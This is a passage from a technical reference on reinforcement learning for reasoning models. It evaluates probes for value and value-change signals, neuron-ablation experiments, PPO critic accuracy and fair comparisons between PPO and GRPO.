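Leaving out paragraphs where the value changes little makes the starting value useful for predicting the direction of the change. A value above 0.7 can't rise by more than 0.3, so every large change from there is a fall, and every large change from below 0.3 is likewise a rise. Suppose a third of the large changes start above 0.7, a third start below 0.3, and the rest start in between and are equally likely to go either way. Guessing the direction from the starting value alone would then be right 83 percent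 of the time and give a Spearman correlation of about 0.58. A probe could achieve this without detecting anything that happened in the paragraph.

The value after the step is also informative about the change. In the three-branch example, the two large changes end at 0.95 and 0.075, so a probe that outputs only the current value would rank them perfectly.

Such a probe would be wrong on steps where the value changes little. In the earlier example with ten steps ending at 0.95, only one involves a large change. If the probe is trained only on large changes and its only input is the current value, it learns to output +0.35 for all ten. That prediction is correct for the one step included in the evaluation but wrong for the other nine. If those nine steps came from one response, the predicted changes would add up to 3.15, although a probability can't rise by more than 1.

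The threshold comparison doesn't resolve this problem, because raising the threshold changes both the training data and the test. The lower correlation at 0.1 could come from noisier estimates, weaker shortcuts or a probe that is poor at predicting small changes. Telling these explanations apart would require scoring all the probes on the same complete set of paragraphs.

### The inputs depend on later text

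Before training the change probe, Xu and colleagues normalised each hidden-state coordinate within each response by subtracting its mean over all the response's tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences in baseline activity between responses, but it also makes the probe's input for an early paragraph depend on text the model hasn't written yet.

For example, suppose a coordinate equals 1 in the first paragraph, 2 in the second, and so on. After normalisation, the coordinate in the first paragraph is −1.22 if the response has three paragraphs of equal length and −1.57 if it has ten. A probe could use this difference to predict the response's length, and longer responses often fail more. But the prefix is the same in both cases, so its true value must be the same.

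A consistency test needs a different normalisation. The simplest is to calculate each coordinate's average and standard deviation once, over the training problems, and use them for every response. The tester could also normalise using only the tokens so far, but the inputs for the first few paragraphs would then be unstable.

### Peaks and troughs in one coordinate

Xu and colleagues present coordinate 1517 in layer 5 as their main "dopamine neuron". It is one of the coordinates that matter most to the change probe. In one response, the model started with low confidence but solved the problem. The coordinate's activity peaked around token 300, where the model reached a key conclusion, and again near the end, where it computed the answer. In another, the model started with high confidence but failed. The activity dipped between tokens 400 and 600, where the model made an error.

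They found the same pattern in two responses to quantitative problems from another collection, Minerva Math. The activity peaked around token 200 of the correct response and dipped between tokens 300 and 400 of the wrong one.

The activity falls back after a peak, whereas a coordinate that tracked the value itself would have stayed high once the model had found the key step. Coordinate 1517 was also among the 50 highest-ranked coordinates in its layer on both datasets, which is unlikely to be luck. If the layer has 5,120 coordinates, one chosen on the first dataset would have about a 1 percent chance of reaching the top 50 on the second at random.

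Four selected plots are weak evidence about timing. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 48 layers of 5,120 coordinates each, about 246,000 in total. If each coordinate had a 1 in 10 chance of peaking or dipping at the right point in a given response, about 25 would match all four plots by chance. Normalisation also gives every coordinate the same amount of variation in every response, so a plot can show clear peaks even when the value hardly changes.

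The coordinate might also peak at a key conclusion and at the final answer simply because it responds to statements of a result. To rule this out, one could compare its activity on responses that state a correct result with its activity on responses that state a wrong one just as confidently. More generally, the event-aligned averages described in the previous section would show whether the coordinate's activity changes at most confirmed jumps and stays flat at matched quiet steps.

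### Predicting success from 1 percent of coordinates

To find the "value neurons", Xu and colleagues ranked the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the value probe, then removed the lowest-ranked. The AUROC barely fell even when only 1 percent remained (about 51 in the 14-billion-parameter model). A similarly small set was enough for the change probe. The value neurons also overlapped more than random selections would, both between datasets and between differently tuned versions of the same model.

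Most of these AUROCs were measured at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the coordinates only need to carry information about how hard the question is for the model. When Xu and colleagues applied a probe trained on MATH500 to GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.692, while question length alone scored 0.661. At the last token of responses to Minerva Math problems, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8 for four models. Results at either position don't show whether the coordinates follow changes in value during the response.

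A small set of coordinates can also be enough to predict value without being unusually informative. Many coordinates carry overlapping information, so a probe retrained on a random 1 percent might do nearly as well. Retraining on random coordinates is an important control for any claim that value information is concentrated in a few of them.

### Zeroing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on these coordinates. They set the top 1 percent of value neurons in one layer to zero and reran the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500. Its accuracy fell from 75.2 percent to between 1.2 and 37.0 percent, depending on the layer. When they zeroed a random 1 percent instead, accuracy stayed between 73.4 and 77.0 percent.

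The effect was much smaller on factual questions, at least in layer 2:

| Benchmark | Task | Original accuracy | After zeroing value neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

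Zeroing the coordinates may harm reasoning more than factual recall because reasoning requires much more text, which gives small amounts of damage more chances to ruin the answer. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that the coordinates may be specific to reward. If zeroing them gave every token a 0.2 percent chance of derailing the response, a 10-token answer would stay intact 98 percent of the time and a 400-token answer only 45 percent. A better comparison would use a long task that requires little reasoning, such as copying or reformatting a passage. It would also include layer 5, where accuracy on MATH500 fell to 1.2 percent, a drop so large that it suggests the model may have stopped producing sensible text.

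One control experiment is less informative than it seems. Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict the next token, zeroed its top 1 percent of coordinates, and found no loss of accuracy. But a language model works by predicting the next token, so zeroing coordinates essential to that prediction should have greatly reduced accuracy. The probe must have selected coordinates that were not essential.

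Coordinates with unusually large values are a more serious concern, since zeroing them could disrupt everything the model does. Xu and colleagues tested four published methods of finding unusually influential coordinates or weights in layer 2. The most harmful method, which targets "rogue dimensions" that dominate comparisons between hidden states, lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on MATH500 and 11.4 on GSM8K. Zeroing the value neurons lowered accuracy by 38.2 and 40.2 points. Large activations therefore probably don't explain the whole drop, but the value neurons may still include some of these coordinates.

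The researchers describe the ablations as preliminary rather than conclusive causal evidence. They say they haven't resolved the overlap with large activations or established whether probes trained on different rollouts would select the same coordinates. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results, but they don't report what it found.

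These experiments all remove coordinates selected by the value probe, so they can't show that the model uses a TD error. Another experiment tested for a link between the two kinds of coordinate. Zeroing the top 20 percent of value neurons in earlier layers of the 14-billion-parameter model shifted the peaks and troughs of coordinate 1517, while zeroing a random 20 percent had little effect. However, zeroing just the top 1 percent in a single layer had already severely impaired the smaller model, so zeroing the top 20 percent could distort almost any later coordinate, whether or not it was related to value.

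### Choosing reasoning steps with the change probe

A change probe can also guide a search, in which the model writes several possible next steps and continues from the ones that score best. Xu and colleagues got an average accuracy of 72.3 percent this way, compared with 67.3 percent for the next best method. A probe trained on MATH500 also worked on GSM8K, where accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B was 94.4 percent, compared with 92.8 percent for a process reward model derived from token probabilities and 90.7 percent for greedy decoding.

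The search result is better evidence than the correlations that the probe is useful, because a search has to score steps that barely change the value as well as those that change it a lot. But it isn't evidence that the probe measures change. All candidate steps from a given prefix start at the same value, so the step with the largest rise also leads to the highest value. For example, if three candidates lead to values of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.075, subtracting a starting value of 0.6 from each doesn't change their order. An accurate value probe would therefore choose the same step as an accurate change probe.

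### Checking the two probes against each other

The most direct test is to run both probes on the same responses. If D(s′) is the change probe's output after a step from prefix s to prefix s′, and V̂ is the value probe's prediction, then without a discount we should have

D(s′) ≈ V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

Both probes should train on every step of the same problems, with inputs that depend only on the text so far. The value probe should learn from final labels or rollout values, since training it on squared TD errors could shrink the jumps in its predictions between steps. For steps that end the response, the reward replaces V̂(s′), the predicted value of the next state.

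Agreement alone isn't enough, because both probes could rely on the same misleading feature. A regression on held-out problems can compare them with independent rollout values:

rollout change = β₀ + β₁ · D(s′) + β₂ · (V̂(s′) − V̂(s)) + β₃ · (token surprise) + β₄ · (position) + error

Token surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token, averaged over the step. It can indicate that something unusual happened, but not whether that event helped or hurt. A coordinate that tracked surprise would peak at both unexpected key steps and unexpected errors. A useful test is therefore whether surprise predicts the size of a change as well as its direction. The starting value V̂(s) should also be a baseline, particularly if a study reports results for large changes separately.

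If the two probes are accurate and agree, the hidden state after a step contains information about how the value changed. If subtracting consecutive value predictions matches the changes estimated from rollouts but the change probe does not, the states probably contain the current value but not the previous one. The change probe may also be poorly trained, and training it on the states before and after the step would help separate these explanations. If it then succeeds, the missing information was in the earlier state. If only the original change probe matches the rollout estimates, noise in the value predictions may be hiding real jumps.

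The change probe also has to pass two consistency tests of its own. Its outputs should average to zero over many next steps sampled from the same prefix. Over complete responses, the first value prediction plus all the predicted changes should equal the outcome on average, including within groups of responses whose first predictions are similar. The probe that outputs +0.35 at every quiet step would fail both tests.

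Xu and colleagues did not compare the two probes in this way, and no later study appears to have done so. In the search experiment, they used baselines built from token probabilities, but they did not use them to test how well the change probe predicts changes in value. Comparing the two probes would need few new continuations. The rollout values used to train a change probe can also train the value probe, and those from held-out problems can serve as the reference for both.

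## How PPO value heads perform on these tests

PPO trains its own token-by-token value predictor, so the same tests can be run on its value head as on a probe. When two groups of researchers compared value heads with rollout values within single responses, the heads did little better than chance at telling which steps helped and which hurt. Value heads might be expected to have an advantage over probes, because training adjusts the whole critic network behind a value head, while a probe has to work with the hidden states of a frozen model.

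### Starting weights and regression target

The critic usually starts as a copy of the initial policy, but it can also start as a reward model, which already outputs a single score. PPO then computes a regression target for each prefix by adding the estimated advantage to the critic's prediction. This is the bootstrapped target described earlier for probes, which ranges from the next prediction at λ = 0 to the final reward at λ = 1.

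Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, say the common default of λ = 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout the task. They recommend λ = 1 for training the critic on long reasoning, because at 0.95 almost none of the final reward reaches the early tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 and also chose 1.

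With λ = 1, the loss is the average over tokens of

( V̂(s) − R )²

where R is the final reward. This is the final-label training described earlier, with squared error. Every token in a response has the same target, and no term in the loss compares neighbouring predictions. A critic that minimised the loss perfectly would output the true values, which are consistent. But for an imperfect critic, the loss doesn't distinguish steady errors, which mostly cancel in the Bellman error, from random ones of the same size, which don't.

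Some training details affect the tests. The loss in Kazemnejad and colleagues' paper first averages over the tokens within each response, which gives tokens in short responses more weight. This can make even an ideally trained predictor drift, as in the earlier example with 10-step and 40-step responses. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over all tokens at once. Yuan and colleagues give wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, so a tester has to add 1 to their critic's predictions and halve the result to get probabilities. The policy also keeps changing, so the critic always learns from responses by a slightly older policy. Both groups give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy, which helps it keep up.

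### How value changes enter the advantages

PPO computes each token's advantage from the TD errors that follow it, using a method called generalized advantage estimation:

Â(t) = δ(t) + λ · δ(t+1) + λ² · δ(t+2) + …

The λ in this formula can differ from the one in the critic's target. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is the predicted change in value across that token. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage is R − V̂(s).

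Suppose the model makes the error from the three-branch example in a single token, writes 100 more tokens and gets the answer wrong. An accurate critic's prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.075 at the error and stays there. A second critic misses the error, so its prediction stays at 0.6.

| λ for the advantages | Critic | Advantage of the error | Advantage of the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accurate | −0.6 | −0.075 |
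| 1 | misses the error | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.95 | accurate | −0.525 | about 0 |
| 0.95 | misses the error | −0.004 | −0.004 |

The true advantages are −0.525 for the error and 0 for the next token. At λ = 1, the critic that misses the error still gives it a negative advantage, but gives every later token the same one. At λ = 0.95, the advantages it gives stay close to zero until shortly before the end of the sequence.

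Wang and colleagues point out that, at λ = 1, the difference between two neighbouring advantages is exactly the predicted change in value:

Â(t) − Â(t+1) = V̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

If the critic gets the sign of the change wrong, it also ranks the two tokens in the wrong order. At the false trigonometry claim described earlier, the rollout value fell by 0.992 while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036, so the policy update treated the text leading into the claim as slightly better than the text after it.

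At λ = 1, an inaccurate critic adds no bias to the policy's training, because its prediction is only a baseline that PPO subtracts from the reward. At lower λ, later predictions partly replace the reward, so their errors can bias the update. Yuan and colleagues argue instead that an inaccurate critic adds no bias at any λ.

### Drift in a critic that starts as a reward model

If a critic's predictions are consistent, the average advantage is zero at every token position, because each TD error averages to zero. Plotting the average advantage against position is therefore a simple test for drift, although researchers rarely describe it as one.

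Yuan and colleagues made such a plot for a critic initialized from a reward model, and the critic failed the test. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. Its predictions therefore rise as the response gets longer, whatever the text contains. The earliest tokens had the highest advantages, which rewarded the policy for writing short responses. Response lengths collapsed, and accuracy on AIME competition problems was only 5.6 percent.

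Value pretraining stopped the responses from collapsing. It trains the critic on responses from a fixed policy with λ = 1 before PPO starts to change the policy. Adding a separate λ for the advantages then brought the AIME score to 41.9 percent.

During pretraining, the critic's value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens are better. But the loss would also fall if the critic were only learning which problems are easy. Measuring its predictions within each problem would distinguish the two explanations.

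### High explained variance and poor ranking

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained critics for two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, and compared their predictions with rollout values from 256 continuations. A standard measure suggested that the critics were good. Explained variance, which ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 across tasks, is

1 − Σ(v − V̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

where v is the reference value of a prefix and v̄ is the average over all prefixes. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always outputs the overall average.

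The critic did much worse on other measures. For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, the share of predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to only about 65 percent. The critic often gave high values to prefixes that nearly always failed and low values to ones that nearly always succeeded. The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did so about 20 percent of the time, as random guessing would.

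These results are compatible because explained variance pools prefixes from all problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with prefixes whose values are 1 or 0.7, and half are hard, with values of 0.3 or 0. All four values are equally common. A critic that outputs 0.85 for every prefix of an easy problem and 0.15 for every prefix of a hard one leaves an error of 0.15 everywhere:

| Source of variance | Amount |
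|---|---|
| Differences between problems | 0.1225 |
| Differences within problems | 0.0225 |
| Total | 0.145 |

A value head that predicts only each problem's average value has an explained variance of 0.1225/0.145 = 0.84, although it can't distinguish between prefixes of the same problem. It would rank the possible next steps from a prefix at random, because they all belong to the same problem. Subtracting each problem's average from both the values and the predictions before calculating explained variance would reveal this failure, because the result would be zero.

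Explained variance also depends on what the predictions are compared with. The same critic would score 0.49 against final outcomes instead of rollout values, and even the true value function would score only 0.58, because outcomes vary by chance. Explained variance can therefore be much lower in a training log that uses outcomes, even if the critic is equally good.

Noise in the reference is unlikely to explain the poor ranking, since estimates from just nine continuations picked the best step with high accuracy. But ties may have inflated that accuracy. If all five steps always lead to success, nine continuations give each step a value of exactly 1, as the reference does, while a critic's outputs will nearly always differ slightly between steps. A repeat of the test should leave out groups in which several steps share the highest value.

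The critic's average error also grew as responses progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. But the error would also grow if the critic predicted each problem's average success rate at every step. If a response starts at value 0.6 and ends at 0 or 1, a constant prediction of 0.6 is exact at the start and wrong by 0.48 on average at the end.

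### Predictions close to the problem's average

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, tested directly whether critics predict the problem's average. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and trained a critic on 40 stored responses per problem. They tested the critic on about 5,000 prefixes from roughly 1,000 mathematics problems, using 20 continuations of each prefix to estimate its reference value.

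| Predictor | Mean absolute error, λ = 0.95 | Mean absolute error, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the 40 responses | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| Critic, on data it had not seen | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| Critic, on its own training data | 0.158 | 0.152 |

The average reward doesn't use a critic, so the λ column doesn't apply to it. The critic predicted reward no better than this average on new data and only slightly better on its training data. Its error was similar because most of its predictions were close to the average.

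Part of each error comes from noise in the reference values, which are estimated from 20 continuations. When the true value is near 0.5, even an exact prediction would differ from such an estimate by about 0.09 on average. This noise affects all the predictors, so they look more alike than they are. But it can't explain why the critic's predictions cluster around the problem's average.

If the critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained behaved similarly, that would account for the high explained variance, the random ranking and the growing error. Such critics, like the constant probe described earlier, could also pass the tests for drift and movement.

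### Sign agreement during PPO training

Wang and colleagues measured changes within responses most directly. At each of five checkpoints of Qwen3-8B-Base, they sampled eight responses from the current policy to each of 64 training-set problems. They compared the signs of the critic's predicted changes with those of the rollout changes, using the anchors and noise filter described earlier.

Sign agreement was 50.34 percent at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last. The final score is probably too low to be explained by chance alone, but a critic can score below 50 percent even if its predictions don't depend on the text. For example, if 60 percent of the rollout changes were rises and the critic's predictions fell 75 percent of the time regardless of the text, the signs would agree 45 percent of the time. The scores should therefore be compared with those of a predictor that always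 guesses the more common direction. Rises can outnumber falls even when the average change is zero, as long as the falls are larger on average.

The share of intervals with any measured change in value also fell during training, from 68 to 49 percent, so part of the decline in agreement could come from scoring a different mix of prefixes.

Comparing critics on a fixed policy removes this problem. The first critic in the table is a standard value head trained on squared error. The second is trained on log loss and has a sigmoid output, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The third is the cumulative critic that Wang and colleagues propose.

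| Critic | Sign agreement, all nonzero changes | Sign agreement, changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% (49.15 to 51.79) | 51.19% (49.57 to 52.69) |
| Standard, log loss | 50.70% (49.29 to 52.13) | 51.14% (49.54 to 52.74) |
| Cumulative, log loss | 52.71% (51.67 to 53.77) | 53.94% (52.59 to 55.33) |

The 95 percent intervals for both standard critics include 50 percent. Switching to log loss made no detectable difference.

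### A critic that adds up its outputs

The cumulative critic uses the fact that changes in log-odds add up across tokens. Its output f at each token is a change in log-odds, and its predicted value is the sum of all outputs so far, converted to a probability:

V̂(t) = sigmoid( f(1) + f(2) + … + f(t) )

If the output at a token is zero, the prediction stays the same. A standard critic has to predict the full value from scratch at every token, so small errors can make its prediction go up and down even when nothing has happened.

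The cumulative critic still learns from the final outcome alone. But each output affects every later prediction, so its gradient is the sum of all the later errors divided by the length of the response, T:

(1/T) · Σ ( V̂(k) − R ), summed over all k ≥ t

This gives each token a different training signal even though every token has the same label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that the outputs match the true changes in log-odds. It also doesn't guarantee that the resulting predictions satisfy the Bellman relation.

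In full PPO training, the cumulative critic started with about the same sign agreement as the standard one. At the last four checkpoints it was ahead by 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points, or 4.9 to 7.4 with the stricter filter. Much of this lead came from the standard critic getting worse, since the cumulative critic still agreed with only about 52 to 53 percent of the signs at the end. The confidence intervals for the lead exclude zero, but they come from resampling responses, and resampling the 64 problems would probably widen them.

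On AIME responses, the cumulative critic's predicted values were also closer to rollout values at every position tested, although its error grew towards the end too.

Training with a cumulative critic and log loss improved the policies much more than it improved sign agreement. Average accuracy on seven mathematics scores rose from 34.6 percent with standard PPO to 41.6 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 37.5 to 45.9 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base. A standard critic with log loss also improved validation accuracy, but by less. A cumulative critic with squared error deteriorated early in training.

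### What a gain of two points means

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much sampling noise limits sign agreement. At the last checkpoint, 1,991 of standard PPO's intervals had a nonzero rollout change, and 1,339 of those changes (67 percent) exceeded one standard error. If the true values had never changed, only about a third would have exceeded it. Roughly half of the nonzero changes were therefore real and half were noise, so a perfect critic would get about 75 percent of the signs right.

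If the fixed-policy comparison had a similar mix, the cumulative critic's 52.71 percent is about a tenth of the way from chance to the score a perfect critic would get. The result is the same under the stricter filter, where the critic scores 53.94 percent and the ceiling is about 87 percent. A good critic would therefore score well above this even with the noise in the reference. The gain is probably real, but the critic still judges the direction of most changes no better than chance.

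Sign agreement also ignores the size of the changes, and the cumulative critic's changes seem to be very small. Wang and colleagues report that its first output had a mean of −0.027 and a standard deviation of 0.005, while later outputs had a standard deviation of 0.0021. If these figures cover all problems and tokens, they have two consequences for the tests in this reference.

The critic would start every response at about 0.49, however easy the problem. On a problem that the policy solves 90 percent of the time, its prediction would have to rise by about 0.4 on average before the end, which is predictable drift. It would also hardly ever jump. The error in the three-branch example changes the log-odds by −2.92, about 1,400 times the standard deviation of the later outputs. Changes that large could occur at no more than one token in two million without raising the standard deviation. The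 critic's predictions would therefore rise or fall gradually, and it could get the sign of a change right over a tenth of a response without reacting to the token that caused it.

Wang and colleagues also report a much larger improvement, of 15 to 20 percentage points, in how often the advantage had the same sign as a reference advantage computed from rollout values. But this measure has little to do with tracking. At λ = 1, the advantage is R − V̂. If the prediction is strictly between 0 and 1, this is always positive for a correct response and always negative for a wrong one, so a constant prediction of 0.5 would get the highest possible score. A standard head trained on squared error can predict above 1 for a correct response or below 0 for a wrong one, which reverses the sign. The measure also counts a mismatch when the rollout value equals the outcome, because the reference advantage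 is then zero. This could happen more often in standard PPO's responses.

So it isn't clear that better tracking caused the gains in accuracy. Keeping predictions between 0 and 1, starting from a moderate value and changing it slowly could all make training more stable. Training a policy with a cumulative critic whose changes within each response have been shuffled could test this. If accuracy stayed the same, the timing of the changes wouldn't matter.

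### Better critics and how researchers tested them

Other attempts to improve PPO's critic show that value heads can help in training, but few tested whether the heads' predictions follow changes within a response.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined value pretraining with several other changes and raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's AIME 2024 score from 5 percent with ordinary PPO to 60 percent. Without value pretraining, the score was 11 percent. For the policy's advantages, they set λ according to the length of the response, l:

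λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l)

λ is 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token response, so each advantage depends mainly on value changes over the next 5 percent of the response. Using a fixed λ instead lowered the score to 45 percent.

Yuan and colleagues likewise got better AIME scores with λ = 0.99 for the advantages (41.9 percent) than with λ = 1 (29.4 percent). Because a lower λ relies more on predicted changes in value, these results are indirect evidence that the changes contain something useful. However, a lower λ also reduces noise and shifts credit towards the end of the response, and either could help even if the critic only predicted the problem's average. Repeating the run with that average in place of the critic would test this. The evidence is also mixed. Kazemnejad and colleagues found λ = 1 best, and when Wang and colleagues ran VAPO on two smaller models, it scored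 2.6 points below standard PPO on one and about the same on the other.

*Start Classifying* (2026) trains the critic with a classification loss. The critic divides the range of possible values into 101 bins and outputs a probability for each. The training target spreads some probability to neighbouring bins, and the predicted value is the probability-weighted average of the bins. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy on five competition benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.7 percent. A critic that used a classification loss to predict only success or failure gave 15.5 percent, so changing the loss alone wasn't enough to improve accuracy.

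The researchers compared predictions with 256 continuations at four positions in each response. The new critic's calibration error was 18 percent lower than the standard critic's, but still 0.21. They also highlight that its advantages were nearly symmetric, averaging about +0.46 for correct responses and −0.46 for wrong ones, whereas the standard critic's averaged +0.23 and −0.60. Symmetry isn't evidence of good values, though, because a critic that always outputs 0.5 has it too. Converting the advantages back to predictions gives a less favourable comparison:

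| Critic | Average prediction, correct responses | Average prediction, wrong responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Binned | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The binned critic was better calibrated but separated correct and wrong responses less.

Chen and colleagues replace the critic with estimates from other responses to the same problem. One method, Numca, averages the final rewards of all responses that have mentioned the same numbers so far. Another, Hista, finds prefixes with similar hidden states and averages their final rewards, giving closer ones more weight. On general mathematics problems, Hista's mean absolute error was 0.145, compared with 0.187 for a PPO critic and 0.208 for the problem's average reward. This suggests that hidden states contain information about value that the critic didn't use.

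Neither Numca nor Hista can be used in a consistency test without changes, because both can use the outcome of the response they are scoring. If a response contains a number that appears in no other response, Numca's estimate from that point on is that response's own final reward. Hista's pool of similar prefixes includes later ones from the same response. A tester would have to exclude the response being scored, which would leave Numca without an estimate for unusual prefixes.

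| Method | Effect on task accuracy | Test against rollout values | Test of changes within a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining and separate λ (Yuan and colleagues) | AIME: 5.6% to 41.9% | none | average advantage by position |
| VAPO (*VAPO*) | AIME 2024: 5% to 60% | none | none |
| Binned critic (*Start Classifying*) | five benchmarks: 15.9% to 18.7% | calibration at four positions | none |
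| Hista (Chen and colleagues) | eight benchmarks, 7B model: 53.1% to 53.6% | mean absolute error | none |
| Numca (Chen and colleagues) | six benchmarks, 1.5B model: 54.1% to 55.5% | mean absolute error | none |
| Cumulative critic (Wang and colleagues) | seven scores, 8B model: 37.5% to 45.9% | error by position | sign agreement |

The accuracy gains aren't comparable between rows because Hista's gain is over DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and Numca's is over GRPO.

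None of these studies measured the Bellman error at individual prefixes or compared the critic's total movement with its starting uncertainty. The data from *Start Classifying* would allow a better test of tracking, since 256 continuations at four positions give three changes in rollout-estimated value per response. Regressing these on the critic's predicted changes would show whether the binned critic follows changes in value or only predicts the average level better.

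## Comparing PPO value heads with probes on GRPO-tuned models

If a probe fitted to a GRPO-tuned model had smaller errors against rollout values than a PPO value head did, that wouldn't show that GRPO gives a model better value information. PPO trains every layer of the critic behind its value head, on a policy that keeps changing, while a tester fits a small probe to a frozen network after training. The two policies also have different true values, so the value head and the probe predict different quantities.

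The difference in true values between the two policies can be enough to determine which predictor has the lower error. On a problem that the PPO-tuned policy solves half the time, a value head that outputs 0.5 at every token has an absolute error of 0.5 once the answer is settled. On a problem that the GRPO-tuned policy solves 95 percent of the time, a probe that outputs 0.95 at every token has an average absolute error of only 0.095 at that point. The probe's error is about a fifth of the value head's, even though neither prediction changes with the text.

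When run on the GRPO policy's responses, the PPO value head still estimates how often the PPO policy would succeed from each prefix, while the rollouts would measure how often the GRPO policy does.

### Training and scoring on equal terms

A fair comparison tunes one copy of a base model with PPO and another with GRPO, using the same problems, sampling settings, length limit and number of responses per update. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) provides a template, comparing two algorithms that start from the same policy and maximise the same objective but compute advantages differently. Its critics for mathematics also receive the reference answer and a solution, which would have to be removed. These extra inputs don't change the true values, since the prompt already determines the correct answer, but they make the values much easier for a critic to predict than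 for a probe without them.

The tester then freezes all the networks and collects responses to held-out problems from the base model and both tuned policies. The policy that generated each response also generates two independent sets of continuations, which the tester uses to estimate the response's rollout values. Each algorithm needs at least three training runs, because a single PPO run and a single GRPO run could differ by chance. At the earlier estimate of $140 per set of continuations, two sets for the base model and each of the six tuned policies would cost about $2,000, not counting the training runs.

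The hidden states can come from a different network than the policy that wrote the response. For example, a tester can run the base model on the GRPO policy's responses and train a probe on the base model's hidden states to predict the GRPO policy's success. This keeps the text, labels and rollout values fixed and changes only the network that supplies the hidden states.

The tester can also train a critic for the GRPO policy after GRPO training, by adding a value head to a copy of the base model and training the whole network on the frozen policy's responses. Chen and colleagues similarly trained a critic on a frozen policy. The critic and the probe then estimate the same values.

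Equalising the number of labels is harder with PPO's original critic, because it trains on so many outcomes. In one of the settings that Wei and colleagues tested, 800 updates of 1,024 responses each would give it about 819,000. Training the probe on those same responses would also be unfair, since older versions of the policy generated most of them. A better comparison trains the probes and the new critics on the same responses from the frozen policy, and repeats this at several sample sizes because small samples favour small predictors. The original critic can be tested both as it was at the end of PPO training and after further training on those responses.

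| Contrast | Responses from | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| New critic and probe on the GRPO policy | GRPO policy | training a whole network instead of a small probe |
| PPO's critic before and after further training | PPO policy | the critic's lag behind a changing policy |
| PPO's value head and a probe on the critic's last layer | PPO policy | whether the head uses what its own network contains |
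| Probes on the critic and on the PPO policy | PPO policy | what value training adds to hidden states |
| Probes on the GRPO policy and on the base model | GRPO policy | what GRPO changes in hidden states |
| Probes on the PPO policy and on the base model | PPO policy | what PPO changes in the policy's hidden states |
| Probes on the base model and on an untrained network | either policy | what pretraining contributes |

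All the predictors go through the same tests of drift, movement, the last step, accuracy within problems and response to confirmed jumps, alongside the baselines described earlier. The problems should again be moderately hard, now for both tuned policies.

Three explanations are possible for a probe that performs well on a GRPO-tuned model, and each predicts a different pattern on the GRPO policy's responses:

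| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| GRPO training produced an internal value signal | the GRPO policy's hidden states give better accuracy within problems and at jumps than the base model's, in every training run |
| Pretraining already had it | both sets of hidden states do about equally well, and both do better than an untrained network and the text baselines |
| The probe learned it | an untrained network's hidden states, or text features alone, do just as well |

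The pattern for GRPO needs one more control, because the GRPO policy may simply represent text in its own style better than the base model does. To check this, the tester can fine-tune the base model to imitate the GRPO policy's responses, both correct and incorrect, without using rewards. If a probe on the resulting model does as well as one on the GRPO policy, familiarity with the text explains the gain.

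### What GRPO's loss requires of hidden states

Ignoring clipping and any penalty for moving away from a reference model, GRPO maximises the sum over tokens of

Â · log π(a | s)

where Â is the response's group-relative score. Hidden states affect this sum only through the probabilities of the next tokens. If two networks assign the same probabilities at every prefix, they have the same loss, even if a probe can read the value from one network and not from the other.

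A policy can also choose good tokens without knowing the value of its current state. Suppose two next steps lead to values of 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy problem, and to 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one. The better step leads by 0.1 in both cases, so the policy can choose it without representing how hard the problem is. Training might still strengthen value information because it could be useful, for example in deciding when to recheck a calculation. But the GRPO loss has no term that compares a value prediction with the outcome or with the next prediction.

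The same is true of the policy in PPO. Its critic is usually a separate network, so the value loss leaves the policy's hidden states alone. And when PPO uses λ = 1, both algorithms push the policy in the same direction on average, apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. At a prefix s, the reward minus the baseline b averages, over the responses that continue with token a, to

V(sa) − b

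Subtracting a baseline adds no bias, so there is no strong reason to expect the PPO policy's hidden states to contain more value information than the GRPO policy's. If PPO does produce more value information, it is more likely to be in the critic.

### Step rewards from shared prefixes

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that when responses in a group begin with the same tokens, GRPO is equivalent to an algorithm that rewards individual steps.

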